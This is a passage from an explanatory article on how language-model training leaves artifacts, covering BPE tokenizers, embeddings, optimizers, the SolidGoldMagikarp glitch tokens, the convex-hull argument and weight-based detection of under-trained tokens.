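# Glitch tokens, massive activations and other training artifacts traced through model internals

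## How a language model is built, and where training can leave marks

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, which an automatic procedure adjusts repeatedly until the predictions fit a very large body of text. Sometimes the procedure leaves behind a training artifact, an unintended feature that comes from how people built or trained the model. The best-known example is probably the string "SolidGoldMagikarp". Cooper and Watkins reported in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* that it belongs to a set of odd vocabulary entries that triggered a previously undocumented failure in OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 models.

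An artifact can enter at almost any stage of building a language model. The stages are easiest to see by following one short text, "The tide is lower", through a model as it predicts what comes next.

### From text to tokens

Models work on tokens, pieces of text that each have their own number in a fixed vocabulary. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), an old data-compression method. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to split words.

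BPE builds its vocabulary from a sample of text. It starts with single characters (many current versions start with bytes), counts every adjacent pair, joins the most frequent pair into a new unit, and repeats. The only setting is the number of merges, and the final vocabulary size is the number of starting symbols plus the number of merges. In a toy example by Sennrich and colleagues, the sample is the four words "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". The first four merges produce "r" with an end-of-word mark, then "lo", then "low", then "er" with the mark. Although "lower" is not in the sample, the learned merges can encode it as "low" plus "er". If the other three words in the example text are whole tokens, the text becomes five tokens: The, tide, is, low, er.

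A merge adds an entry to the vocabulary and never deletes one, so intermediate pieces stay in it. Sennrich and colleagues noted in a footnote that their vocabulary contained "safeguar", although every "safeguar" in their training text had been merged into "safeguard", which left the entry's number unused in that text.

The tokenizer is usually trained before the model. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) describes it as a separately trained component, built on a smaller dataset that ideally resembles the model's training text. The method doesn't enforce this resemblance, and developers often reuse a tokenizer from an earlier model. For example, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a pair of large open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a tokenizer inherited from the previous generation, with about 128,000 entries and a few new special tokens. The models'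 training text was a newly enlarged collection of more than 32 trillion tokens. When a string is common in the tokenizer's dataset but absent from the model's training text, it gets a token that the model learns almost nothing about.

### Embeddings and the residual stream

Each token number selects one row of a large matrix. That row is the token's input embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token when the model reads it. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and used embeddings of 512 numbers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger of the two DeepSeek models, uses 7,168. With 128,000 tokens, its matrix has roughly 900 million weights, and the model uses each row only when that row's token appears in the input.

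The five embeddings start five running vectors, one for each position in the text. Every layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back in. This running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, but whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless something cancels it. For the token at position $i$, after $L$ layers,

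$$x_i^{(L)} = x_i^{(0)} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} f_l,$$

where $x_i^{(0)}$ is the input embedding and $f_l$ is what layer $l$ added at that position. The sum has a consequence that comes up again with outlier dimensions. Since layers read from the stream and write to it through matrices, one could rotate the whole space, rotate the matrices to match, and get the same behaviour. On paper, then, no single coordinate should be special.

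Some recent models modify this design. DeepSeek-V4 keeps four parallel residual streams and mixes them between layers, using a matrix constrained so that it cannot amplify the signal. Each layer's output is still added to what is already there.

### What the layers do

A transformer layer has two parts. The first is attention, which moves information between positions. An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes three vectors at every position, by multiplying the residual stream with three learned matrices: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The head compares the query at position $i$ with the key at each position $j$ up to and including $i$, and turns the comparisons into weights:

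$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad r_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j.$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ stops the dot products from growing with that length. Taking exponentials and dividing by their sum is called the softmax. Another matrix maps the result $r_i$ back to the width of the residual stream, and the head adds the output to the stream. In the example, a head at "er" might put most of its weight on "low", and so bring to the last position the information that the word is about height. The head can't use later positions, because they contain the tokens the model has to predict.

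Softmax weights are always positive and add up to 1, so an attention head has no direct way to give every token zero weight, even when no earlier token is useful.

The second part of the layer is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. In the version of Vaswani and colleagues it multiplies the vector by one matrix, sets all negative results to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix:

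$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \max(0,\, xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2.$$

Many large models now replace the single MLP with a "mixture of experts", a set of MLPs, only a few of which run for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 384 experts in each layer and uses six for each token, plus one that always runs.

Before each part reads the residual stream, a normalization step brings the vector to a standard size. The older form, LayerNorm, subtracts the average of the coordinates and divides by their spread. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, argued that the subtraction was unnecessary and dropped it:

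$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_i = \frac{x_i}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}\, g_i, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j^2},$$

with $d$ the number of coordinates and $g_i$ a learned gain for each. Their version matched LayerNorm in quality and ran faster. Llama, Mistral and Qwen, three widely used families of open models, all have it, according to the textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

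Doubling every coordinate of a vector doesn't change RMSNorm's output, but a single extreme value can shrink all the other coordinates. For example, a vector of 4,096 coordinates all equal to 1 has an RMS of 1, so with every gain also at 1, it passes through unchanged. If one coordinate is raised to 1,000, the RMS rises to about 15.7, and the other 4,095 coordinates come out at about 0.06.

### From the last vector to a prediction

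After the final layer and one more normalization, the vector at the last position, call it $h$, has to become a prediction. The model holds a second set of token vectors for this, the output embeddings, and the score of a token $t$ is a dot product:

$$\mathrm{logit}_t = h \cdot e_t.$$

A softmax turns the logits into probabilities. After "The tide is lower", $h$ should point in much the same direction as the output embedding of "than", but not that of "SolidGoldMagikarp".

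Some models use one matrix for both the input and output embeddings, which are then called "tied". Vaswani and colleagues tied the embeddings in their model, and GPT-2 and Google's Gemma also have tied embeddings. Llama and most of the other models that Land and Bartolo examined use two separate matrices, so their embeddings are untied. The choice affects what happens to a token that never occurs in training. Every output embedding takes part in every prediction, if only as a wrong answer, so learning from a prediction adjusts all of them. It adjusts an untied input embedding only when that token is in the text.

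### How training changes the weights

Training begins with small, mostly random weights. In each training step, the model reads a batch of text and predicts the next token at every position. The loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave the token that came next. The gradient, computed with calculus, is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. An optimizer uses it to adjust every weight slightly. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller of the DeepSeek models, used batches of 75.5 million tokens for most of its training. At that size, 32 trillion tokens take more than 400,000 steps.

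The standard optimizer is Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced. For each weight it keeps two running averages, one of recent gradients ($m$) and one of their squares ($v$). The update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\, \frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \epsilon},$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, the hats mark a correction for the first steps, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The division cancels the scale of the gradient. A weight with a steady gradient of 0.001 and a weight with a steady gradient of 10 both move by about $\alpha$ per step. Because Adam does this one number at a time, it does treat individual coordinates as special, and Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, provisionally blame it for the coordinates that stand out in trained models.

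The newest models no longer use Adam for every weight. DeepSeek trained most of DeepSeek-V4 with an optimizer called Muon, which rescales the update to a whole weight matrix so that it is about equally strong in all directions. DeepSeek kept a variant of Adam for the embeddings, the output layer and the normalization gains. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) describes the same split in much smaller research models.

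That variant is AdamW. The W stands for weight decay, which shrinks each weight by a small fixed fraction at every step, regardless of its gradient, to keep weights from growing unnecessarily. Programmers used to get a similar effect by adding a penalty on large weights to the loss. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) showed that the two methods are not equivalent with Adam. Adam rescales the penalty along with the rest of the gradient, so weights with large gradients shrink too little. AdamW avoids this by applying the shrinking separately from the gradient rescaling.

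In common implementations, the fraction is the learning rate times a decay setting. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash's values, $2.7 \times 10^{-4}$ and 0.1, a weight loses 0.0027 percent per step. That is negligible for a weight that training keeps adjusting. But the untied input embedding of a token that never appears changes only through decay, which halves it about every 26,000 steps, so little of it would be left after a full training run.

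Each of these numbers must be stored in a limited number of bits. The most common format in language-model training is BF16, which *ZipCCL* (2026) describes as one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the digits. The older 32-bit format, FP32, also has eight exponent bits, so BF16 covers the same range with far less precision. Between 512 and 1,024, BF16 can represent only every fourth whole number, so adding 1 to 1,000 still gives 1,000. Even so, *A Study of BFLOAT16 for Deep Learning Training* (2019) reports the same results as with FP32, in the same number of steps, on tasks from image classification to language modelling. Sensitive operations such as the optimizer's updates generally still run in FP32. There is pressure to use even fewer bits, though, and DeepSeek-V4 stores some of its weights in four.

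### Where an artifact can start

The stages above give six places to look for a cause.

- The tokenizer may have entries for strings that the model hardly ever meets.
- The pretraining data, the huge body of general text, may contain material that distorts what the model learns, such as the same documents many times over.
- The fine-tuning data, a much smaller set of examples with which developers later shape the model's answers, may include faulty ones.
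- The optimizer may favour certain coordinates for reasons unrelated to language.
- The architecture may force a workaround, as when softmax obliges a head with nothing to fetch to put its weight somewhere.
- The arithmetic may round away a difference that mattered.

Artifacts can arise without any mistake in the code, and some are harmless. They often show up far from their origin. For example, the cause of an undertrained embedding in the model's weights may be a text sample that someone collected for the tokenizer before the model existed.

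### Ways of looking inside

Researchers have traced artifacts with a fairly small set of tools:

- Statistics of weights, which need no input text at all. Land and Bartolo, for instance, rank tokens by the length of their input embeddings.
- Sizes of activations, the numbers a model computes for a particular input. DeepSeek's engineers found that sudden jumps in the loss went together with outliers in the expert layers.
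- Attention maps, which display the weights $A_{ij}$ of a head as a grid.
- Ablation, which means setting a part to zero and measuring what gets worse.
- Decoders that turn activations into words.

Ablation is the only one of these methods that tests for cause, since the others can only show that two things occur together. It is simple to carry out because each head adds its output to the residual stream, so removing a head deletes one term from a sum.

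Decoders are the newest of these tools. One example is the natural language autoencoder, which *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) credits to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation in text, and a second copy learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the text must have carried much of the information, but some of its sentences may still be false. Chen (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that as training goes on, the descriptions become more useful for predicting what the model will do, but also include more details that nothing in the context supports.

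## The SolidGoldMagikarp tokens: strings that GPT models could not repeat

Jessica Rumbelow (the Cooper of Cooper and Watkins) and Matthew Watkins found the SolidGoldMagikarp tokens by accident in January 2023. They were at SERI MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, building a tool that searches for the prompt most likely to make a language model produce a chosen word. The search moves through the space of embeddings, so it depends on related tokens lying close together. To see how close related tokens were, they examined the embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J, an open model that uses GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

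### Odd strings near the cluster centres

They sorted the embeddings with k-means, which divides points into clusters by assigning each point to the nearest cluster centre. Most clusters grouped related words. To see what each cluster was about, they looked up the token closest to its centre, and the same few strings kept turning up across clusters. Some were control characters, and others were long and unfamiliar, such as " TheNitromeFan", "cloneembedreportprint" and " SolidGoldMagikarp". (Many GPT-2 tokens begin with a space, which is part of the token.) These tokens rarely belonged to the clusters they turned up for, because they were even closer to the centre of another cluster.

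Rumbelow and Watkins found that many of the strings had embeddings near the centroid, or average, of all 50,257 token embeddings. *SolidGoldMagikarp II* reports that in GPT-J, " SolidGoldMagikarp" is 0.063 from the centroid, while the average token is 1.003 from it. They had first guessed, wrongly, that the strings had the shortest embeddings, meaning those with the smallest norms.

Such a token would keep appearing because it can be closer to a cluster's centre than a typical member of the cluster is. Suppose the members of a cluster all lie at distance 1 from the overall centroid, and the cluster's centre lies at distance 0.4 from it. The members' typical distance from their own centre is then $\sqrt{1^2 - 0.4^2} \approx 0.92$, while a token at the overall centroid is only 0.4 away. The position of the origin doesn't matter, because k-means depends only on distances between points.

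The odd strings were not close to the centroid in every model. In GPT2-small, " externalToEVA" was the closest token to the centroid, at a distance of 1.53 against an average of 3.39, but "inventoryQuantity", another odd string, was among the farthest, at 5.23. In GPT2-xl, the largest GPT-2 model, the odd strings tended to lie as far from the centroid as possible, and the closest tokens were common ones such as " It" and " That". Distance from the centroid therefore helped to find candidates but could not define them.

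### What happened when people asked for the strings

Web searches turned up little about the strings, so the two researchers asked ChatGPT about them. It treated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as the word "distribute". Several other strings also had regular substitutes, such as "182" for " TheNitromeFan" and " reception" for " guiActiveUn".

Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins searched systematically by asking davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens. They set the temperature to 0, which should make a model always choose the highest-scoring token. Automatic matching ruled out all but a few thousand tokens. They then asked ChatGPT to repeat the remaining tokens in lists of 50, which narrowed the set to 374. They judged 133 of these "truly weird" and 241 "merely confused". The confused ones were often word fragments,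 such as "bsite", which ChatGPT repeated as "website".

davinci-instruct-beta gave stranger replies to the weird tokens. Across twelve wordings of the request, it often evaded the question ("I can't hear you") or spelled out unrelated words letter by letter. Sometimes it told the user that they lacked authorization. It answered "You're a jerk." for "StreamerBot". The researchers estimated that about 15 percent of the completions contained " newcom", an ordinary token that the model could repeat, but they found no explanation for this.

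Replies also changed from one run to the next at temperature 0, which should prevent such variation. When asked for " guiActiveUn", the model answered "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana" about equally often. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that several continuations had almost the same score, so rounding errors determined which one the model produced.

The substitutions were more stable. In *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), a Twitter exchange three days before the first post, one participant noted that ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 reliably gave "distribute" for " SolidGoldMagikarp", while text-davinci-002 gave "disperse". The participant used such differences to work out which base model each instruction-following model came from.

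These replies made the tokens famous, but they are weak evidence about the cause, because nobody outside OpenAI could inspect GPT-3's weights and instruction training had shaped the answers. Rumbelow and Watkins ran a simpler test on three open models that had no instruction training. Each prompt showed three strings, each followed by a copy of itself, and then a fourth string for the model to copy.

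| Model | 85 odd tokens | 100 English words | 100 nonsense strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 21% | 82% | 89% |
| GPT2-xl | 51% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-J | 20% | 100% | 100% |

The nonsense strings were presumably absent from the models' training data too, but the tokenizer splits them into short, familiar tokens. The difficulty therefore comes from particular tokens, not from unfamiliar text in general. GPT2-xl, whose odd tokens lie far from the centroid, repeated its odd tokens best. The researchers wondered whether closeness to the centroid makes a token harder to repeat, but three models are too few to tell.

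In some cases the token seems to have worked like a blank. A commenter under the first post asked ChatGPT to repeat "2+5=ertodd" exactly and received "2+5=7".

Other readers saw hidden meanings in the output. One of them gave GPT-3 a list of the tokens, described it as a coded language, and asked how the language's inventor might describe itself. GPT-3 produced a speech about a powerful being. Another reader sent the same prompt without the tokens, and the reply still began "I am a sentient being".

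### Where the strings came from

*SolidGoldMagikarp III* collected the origins of many of the strings. SolidGoldMagikarp is the name of a Reddit user who took part in r/counting, a forum whose members count upwards together, one number per comment. At least five other usernames from the forum's leaderboard became tokens, in whole or in part. One, davidjl123, had posted there 163,477 times, according to the software developer Simon Willison.

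Ten tokens came from files of the space-flight game Kerbal Space Program. "ForgeModLoader" appears in Minecraft logs, "PsyNetMessage" appears in logs from the game Rocket League, and "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" comes from the code of online shops. A large group came from Puzzle & Dragons, a Japanese mobile game. Three tokens in that group are parts of the Japanese rendering of "thirty-one", probably because the ice-cream chain Baskin-Robbins, with its 31 flavours, once had a dungeon in the game. Nobody found a source for "?????-?????-".

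Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the models handled these strings poorly because OpenAI had built the vocabulary from raw web text but trained the models on more carefully selected text. A quality filter would probably remove comments that contain only a number, like those in the counting threads. The token " SolidGoldMagikarp" would then have remained in the vocabulary but appeared almost nowhere in the training text.

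OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* documents part of this account for GPT-3. It lists the same encoding for GPT-3 as for GPT-2, so OpenAI trained GPT-3 on newer text but reused GPT-2's vocabulary.

For GPT-2 itself, the mismatch between the tokenizer's text and the model's training text is an inference. One critic pointed out that OpenAI's paper on GPT-2 mentions no separate sample for the tokenizer, and that vocabularies are usually built from the training text. But another commenter reported that " TheNitromeFan" doesn't occur in OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training text. Since the string must have been common in whatever text produced its token, this favours a mismatch, though a reconstruction can differ from the original.

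Some of these tokens can arise without a mismatch between the tokenizer's training data and the model's, because BPE leaves behind intermediate tokens as it builds longer ones. Sennrich and colleagues noticed one such leftover, "safeguar". The odd strings include families built this way, such as "reportprint", "embedreportprint", "cloneembedreportprint" and "rawdownloadcloneembedreportprint". The shorter ones were probably steps toward the longest, and the tokenizer rarely uses them once the longest exists.

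Tokens are numbered in the order in which they were merged. *A new class of glitch tokens*, a 2024 post, uses this order to spot tokens left over from building longer ones. " TheNitrome" is number 42,089 and " TheNitromeFan" is number 42,090, so the shorter string probably rarely appeared outside the longer one. The post also reports that " practition" occurs only 13 times in OpenWebText, because " practitioner" and " practitioners" have their own tokens. Its author doubts that most glitch tokens were missing from the training text, but left the argument for a later post.

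### The convex-hull argument

The tokens' position near the centroid led one reader of the posts to think that a token in the middle of all the others might be impossible to output, whatever the rest of the model computes. Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020) had already proved the underlying mathematical result for language models in general in *Stolen Probability*.

Suppose a token's output embedding $e_0$ is a weighted average of others:

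$$e_0 = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i e_i, \qquad a_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i = 1.$$

Taking the dot product with the model's final vector $h$, which produces the logits, gives

$$h \cdot e_0 = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\,(h \cdot e_i) \le \max_i\,(h \cdot e_i).$$

The surrounded token's embedding $e_0$ is a weighted average of other tokens' embeddings, so its logit is the same weighted average of their logits and can't exceed the largest of them. The token can at best tie for the highest score, so greedy decoding, which always takes the highest-scoring token, never strictly prefers it. The set of all weighted averages of a group of points is their convex hull. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

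Take four tokens with the output embeddings $A = (2,0)$, $B = (-1,2)$, $C = (-1,-2)$ and $D = (0,0)$. Adding the first three and dividing by three gives $(0,0)$, so $D$ is their plain average. The logits for a few choices of $h$ are:

| $h$ | $A$ | $B$ | $C$ | $D$ | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | $A$ |
| $(0,1)$ | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | $B$ |
| $(0,-1)$ | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 | $C$ |
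| $(-1,0)$ | −2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | $B$ and $C$ |

No other $h$ would make $D$ more likely than all three other tokens. The logits of $A$, $B$ and $C$ always add up to zero, so unless all three are zero, at least one is positive and exceeds the logit of $D$. If the model samples instead of decoding greedily, $D$ can still appear, but its probability never exceeds 1/4, the value it has when $h$ is zero.

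Moving all four points by the same amount changes every logit equally, so their ranking stays the same. The result therefore depends on where a token lies relative to the others, not on the length of its embedding. The result also assumes that the output layer adds no bias (a separate constant) to each token's score. If $D$ had a bias of 1 and the other tokens had none, $D$ would win whenever $h$ is close to zero.

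### Testing the idea

The reader who proposed this explanation drew 3 million random directions for $h$ and recorded which GPT-J token scored highest for each, because they couldn't compute the hull of 50,257 points in 4,096 dimensions. If all tokens had been equally likely to score highest, each would have done so about 60 times. But 510 tokens never did, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" and 84 more of the 133 weird tokens. When the reader replaced GPT-J's embeddings with random ones, every token scored highest at least 16 times.

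The overlap is striking, but it does not prove that these tokens are inside the hull. A token on the edge can lose 3 million times if it wins only in a narrow range of directions. The first 93 tokens in the vocabulary are the letters, digits and punctuation marks of an American keyboard. Of these, 72 also never won, though language models write many of them constantly. The other 48 weird tokens won at least once, so they cannot be interior points.

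*Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) had already described an exact test for whether any vector gives a particular token the highest score. The test starts with the token's own embedding as the vector. If another token scores higher, it reflects the vector across the boundary between the two tokens and tries again. If many such steps fail, it uses linear programming, which either finds a suitable vector or proves that none exists.

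They checked seven language models, including GPT-2, and found that every token could be the model's top prediction. The search needed fewer than 1.2 steps per token on average. Of 143 translation models, 13 had tokens that could never be the top prediction, mostly rare fragments. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) applied their code to two more transformers and found no such words.

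The number of dimensions probably explains much of this. GPT2-small's embeddings have 768 dimensions. Demeter and colleagues had found a strong effect in small recurrent networks, an older design. In one model with 50 dimensions, the 500 most favoured interior words reached an average peak probability of only 0.004 percent, against 44.3 percent for the most favoured other words. In a stronger model with 200 dimensions, the figures were 40.0 and 97.3 percent.

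The convex hull therefore can't explain the failures in the GPT-2 model that Grivas and colleagues checked, and the random directions don't settle whether it does in GPT-J. A weaker version of the explanation may still hold because, as Grivas and colleagues noted, a vector that puts a token first can exist and yet be very hard for the earlier layers to produce.

The argument also applies only to the output of a single token, and a model can often write the same string with several shorter tokens, such as "Sky" and "dragon" for " Skydragon". It does not explain why ChatGPT read " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute".

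### Tied embeddings and the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-3

A commenter under the first post raised the more basic objection that GPT-2's embeddings may be a poor guide to GPT-3. GPT-2's embeddings are tied, meaning the model uses the same vector for a token as input and as output. Training therefore moves an unseen token's vector to wherever its logit will be low, but never adjusts the vector to represent the token as input.

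The commenter believed that GPT-3's embeddings are untied, meaning that each token has separate input and output vectors, although OpenAI has not released the weights needed to check this. If so, the model misreads an unseen token because its input vector stays meaningless. Training also lowers the output vector's score in every context, so the model avoids producing the token. This would explain both behaviours without requiring the token to be inside the hull.

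GPT-J also has untied embeddings, which makes it the better stand-in for GPT-3 but makes the random-direction test harder to interpret. The proof behind that test assumed a single matrix for input and output, and the test's write-up mentions only GPT-J's "token embeddings". If those were the input embeddings, the result is little evidence of what GPT-J can output.

Tying alone can't explain where the tokens end up. GPT2-small and GPT2-xl are both tied, yet most of the odd tokens lie near the centroid in one and far from it in the other. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the two models may have started from different random values. They proposed looking at saved copies from different stages of training to see how the vectors had moved.

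### What OpenAI changed

According to a note added to the first post on 14 February 2023, nine days after publication, ChatGPT appeared to have been "patched". The strange replies continued in OpenAI's developer playground, particularly with davinci-instruct-beta. OpenAI does not seem to have explained what it did to ChatGPT that week, or whether the post was the reason.

OpenAI lists the tokenizer encoding r50k_base for GPT-3 models such as davinci, p50k_base for text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, and cl100k_base, which has about 100,000 tokens, for GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. In June 2023 Willison confirmed that the model then behind ChatGPT used cl100k_base. GPT-4o moved to another encoding, o200k_base. The Docs.rs documentation for *tiktoken-rs*, an independent version of OpenAI's tokenizer library, also lists o200k_base for the GPT-5 series.

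A new vocabulary would fix most of the old cases by itself. If " SolidGoldMagikarp" has no token of its own, the tokenizer splits it into familiar pieces, which models can copy. This may have happened to ChatGPT in February, but that is an inference from the timing. OpenAI's list doesn't include reasons for the new encodings, and a larger vocabulary has other advantages, such as shorter token sequences.

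The new vocabulary did not end the problem. Willison reported that GPT-4 misread " davidjl" as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". The token number given for the string, 23282, comes from the old GPT-2 vocabulary, so the misreading is better evidence than the number that the string still had a token. A commenter on *The spelling miracle*, a post about GPT-3's spelling, also noted that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have glitch tokens. Replacing the tokenizer had removed particular strings, but a new vocabulary can contain new under-trained tokens. Finding them by asking a model to repeat its whole vocabulary is slow.

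## Finding under-trained tokens from the weights, and the tokenizer errors this exposed

Rumbelow and Watkins had to prompt a model with its whole vocabulary because they had no dependable way to predict which tokens would fail. Land and Bartolo used the weights to narrow the search. They looked for under-trained tokens, which they define as tokens that rarely or never appeared in the training data. Other researchers define glitch tokens by the model's behaviour alone and find more of them. Land and Bartolo check the tokenizer for entries it can't produce, rank the remaining tokens by a number computed from the embeddings, and prompt the model with only the 2 percent most likely to be under-trained according to that ranking.

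### Decoding and re-encoding each token

The tokenizer check doesn't require a model. It decodes a token's ID into text, encodes that text again, and compares the result with the original ID. If the tokenizer returns different tokens, Land and Bartolo call the original token unreachable, since no ordinary input will produce it.

They treat two kinds of entry separately. Computers store an emoji or a Chinese character as several bytes, and some tokens hold only some of those bytes. These tokens can't be turned into text on their own, so the check doesn't apply to them. Control tokens, such as the marker for the end of a document, often fail the check because many tokenizers are designed not to produce them from text a user typed.

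Most of the tokens from the previous section are reachable, because the tokenizer will use them if someone types the string. Finding tokens that are reachable but rare requires examining how training changed their embeddings.

### Short input embeddings

When a token never appears in training, only weight decay changes its untied input embedding, multiplying it by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the decay setting. After $T$ steps at a constant learning rate, the length (norm) of the embedding $E_t$ is

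$$\lVert E_t^{(T)} \rVert = (1-\eta\lambda)^T\, \lVert E_t^{(0)} \rVert \approx e^{-\eta\lambda T}\, \lVert E_t^{(0)} \rVert.$$

Weight decay shrinks the embedding of a token that never appears in training, while a token that appears occasionally gets updates that usually keep its embedding longer. Land and Bartolo therefore rank tokens by embedding norm and start with the shortest. The ranking can work even if the developers exempt embeddings from weight decay, because an unseen token then keeps its small random starting vector while training usually lengthens the others.

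### Output embeddings that point the same way

The norm is less useful in models with tied embeddings, where every prediction adjusts every token's vector. For these models, Land and Bartolo use the vector's direction instead.

The reason unused tokens share a direction is visible in the gradient. Let $h$ be the model's final vector, $u_t$ the output embedding of token $t$, and $p_t$ the probability the model gives it. The gradient of the loss with respect to $u_t$ is

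$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_t} = \begin{cases} (p_t - 1)\,h & \text{if } t \text{ is the next token,}\\ p_t\,h & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Gradient descent moves a token's output embedding towards the final vector $h$ when that token is the correct answer, and away from $h$ otherwise. The embedding of a token that never occurs is therefore only pushed away. If the final vectors share a component, these pushes add up in the same direction for every unused token.

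Land and Bartolo reason that the model can use this by keeping a constant vector $c$ in the residual stream and giving unused tokens embeddings near $-c$. This vector then contributes about $-\lVert c \rVert^2$ to each of those tokens' logits, whatever the text.

To find that direction, they take a set $K$ of tokens that are known to be unused. Many vocabularies contain placeholders that developers reserved for later, and some embedding matrices have spare rows beyond the end of the vocabulary. The indicator is the cosine distance from the average of these embeddings:

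$$\bar u = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k \in K} u_k, \qquad d(t) = 1 - \frac{u_t \cdot \bar u}{\lVert u_t \rVert\, \lVert \bar u \rVert}.$$

A distance near 0 means the token's embedding points in nearly the same direction as the average unused embedding. Suppose embeddings have two dimensions and the average unused one is $(-2, 0)$. A token at $(-1.5, 0.2)$ has a distance of about 0.01 and may be under-trained. A token at $(0.5, 1.5)$ has a distance of about 1.32 and is probably an ordinary word.

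Known unused tokens are also a more reliable reference point than the centroid that Rumbelow and Watkins tried, because other unused tokens should end up near them wherever training moves the group.

The drawback is that someone has to supply the first few unused tokens. For an unfamiliar model with tied embeddings, the procedure suggested in the published code is to start with a guess, look at the first results, and replace the guess with better examples.

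### Testing the candidates

An odd embedding doesn't prove that the model mishandles the token, so Land and Bartolo test each candidate with several repetitive prompts that make it the obvious next token. They count it as under-trained if its probability stays below 1 percent in all of them. They typically confirmed 5 to 50 percent of the candidates, or about 0.1 to 1 percent of a model's vocabulary.

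OLMo v1.7 allowed the most direct test of the indicators because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, had published the training data, so each token's occurrences could be counted. Tokens with low indicator values tended to occur rarely in that data. Prompting confirmed 175 of the 993 candidates in the top 2 percent as under-trained. Prompting with all 49,575 testable tokens confirmed 191. If those 191 include the 175, the ranking found about 92 percent of the confirmed tokens with a fiftieth of the prompts.

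The 2 percent cut-off limits how many tokens are checked and does not estimate how many are under-trained. Most of OLMo's candidates turned out to be fine, and if more than 2 percent of a vocabulary were under-trained, the method would miss some of those tokens.

### Same data, different tokenizer

Land and Bartolo's results for three open models come close to an experiment on whether a mismatch between the tokenizer's data and the model's data produces under-trained tokens. EleutherAI trained both GPT-J and GPT-NeoX on the Pile, its own large text collection. It reused GPT-2's vocabulary for GPT-J but built a new one from the Pile for GPT-NeoX. OLMo later used GPT-NeoX's vocabulary but was trained on a different collection, Dolma.

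| Model | Source of the vocabulary | Training text | Confirmed under-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | GPT-2 | The Pile | 200 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX | The Pile | The Pile | 10 of 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 | The Pile (from GPT-NeoX) | Dolma | 175 of 993 |

GPT-J and GPT-NeoX were trained on the same text, but GPT-J, which reuses GPT-2's vocabulary, has twenty times as many under-trained tokens. OLMo uses GPT-NeoX's vocabulary but was trained on different text, and it also has more under-trained tokens than GPT-NeoX. So the problem is a mismatch between the vocabulary and the training text, rather than a fault in either one.

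The models also differ in size and in how their developers trained them, so the comparison isn't controlled. Still, it is hard to think of another difference that would produce this pattern. The ten tokens left in GPT-NeoX suggest that matching the data doesn't remove every case, because BPE still leaves intermediate pieces behind.

### Single documents and a wrong flag

The training data for StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models, is public, so Land and Bartolo could trace some of its under-trained tokens to single documents. BPE counts how often a pair occurs, regardless of how many documents contain it, so one file that repeats a strange string thousands of times can put that string in the vocabulary. That file may then appear only once among the trillions of tokens used to train the model, or not at all.

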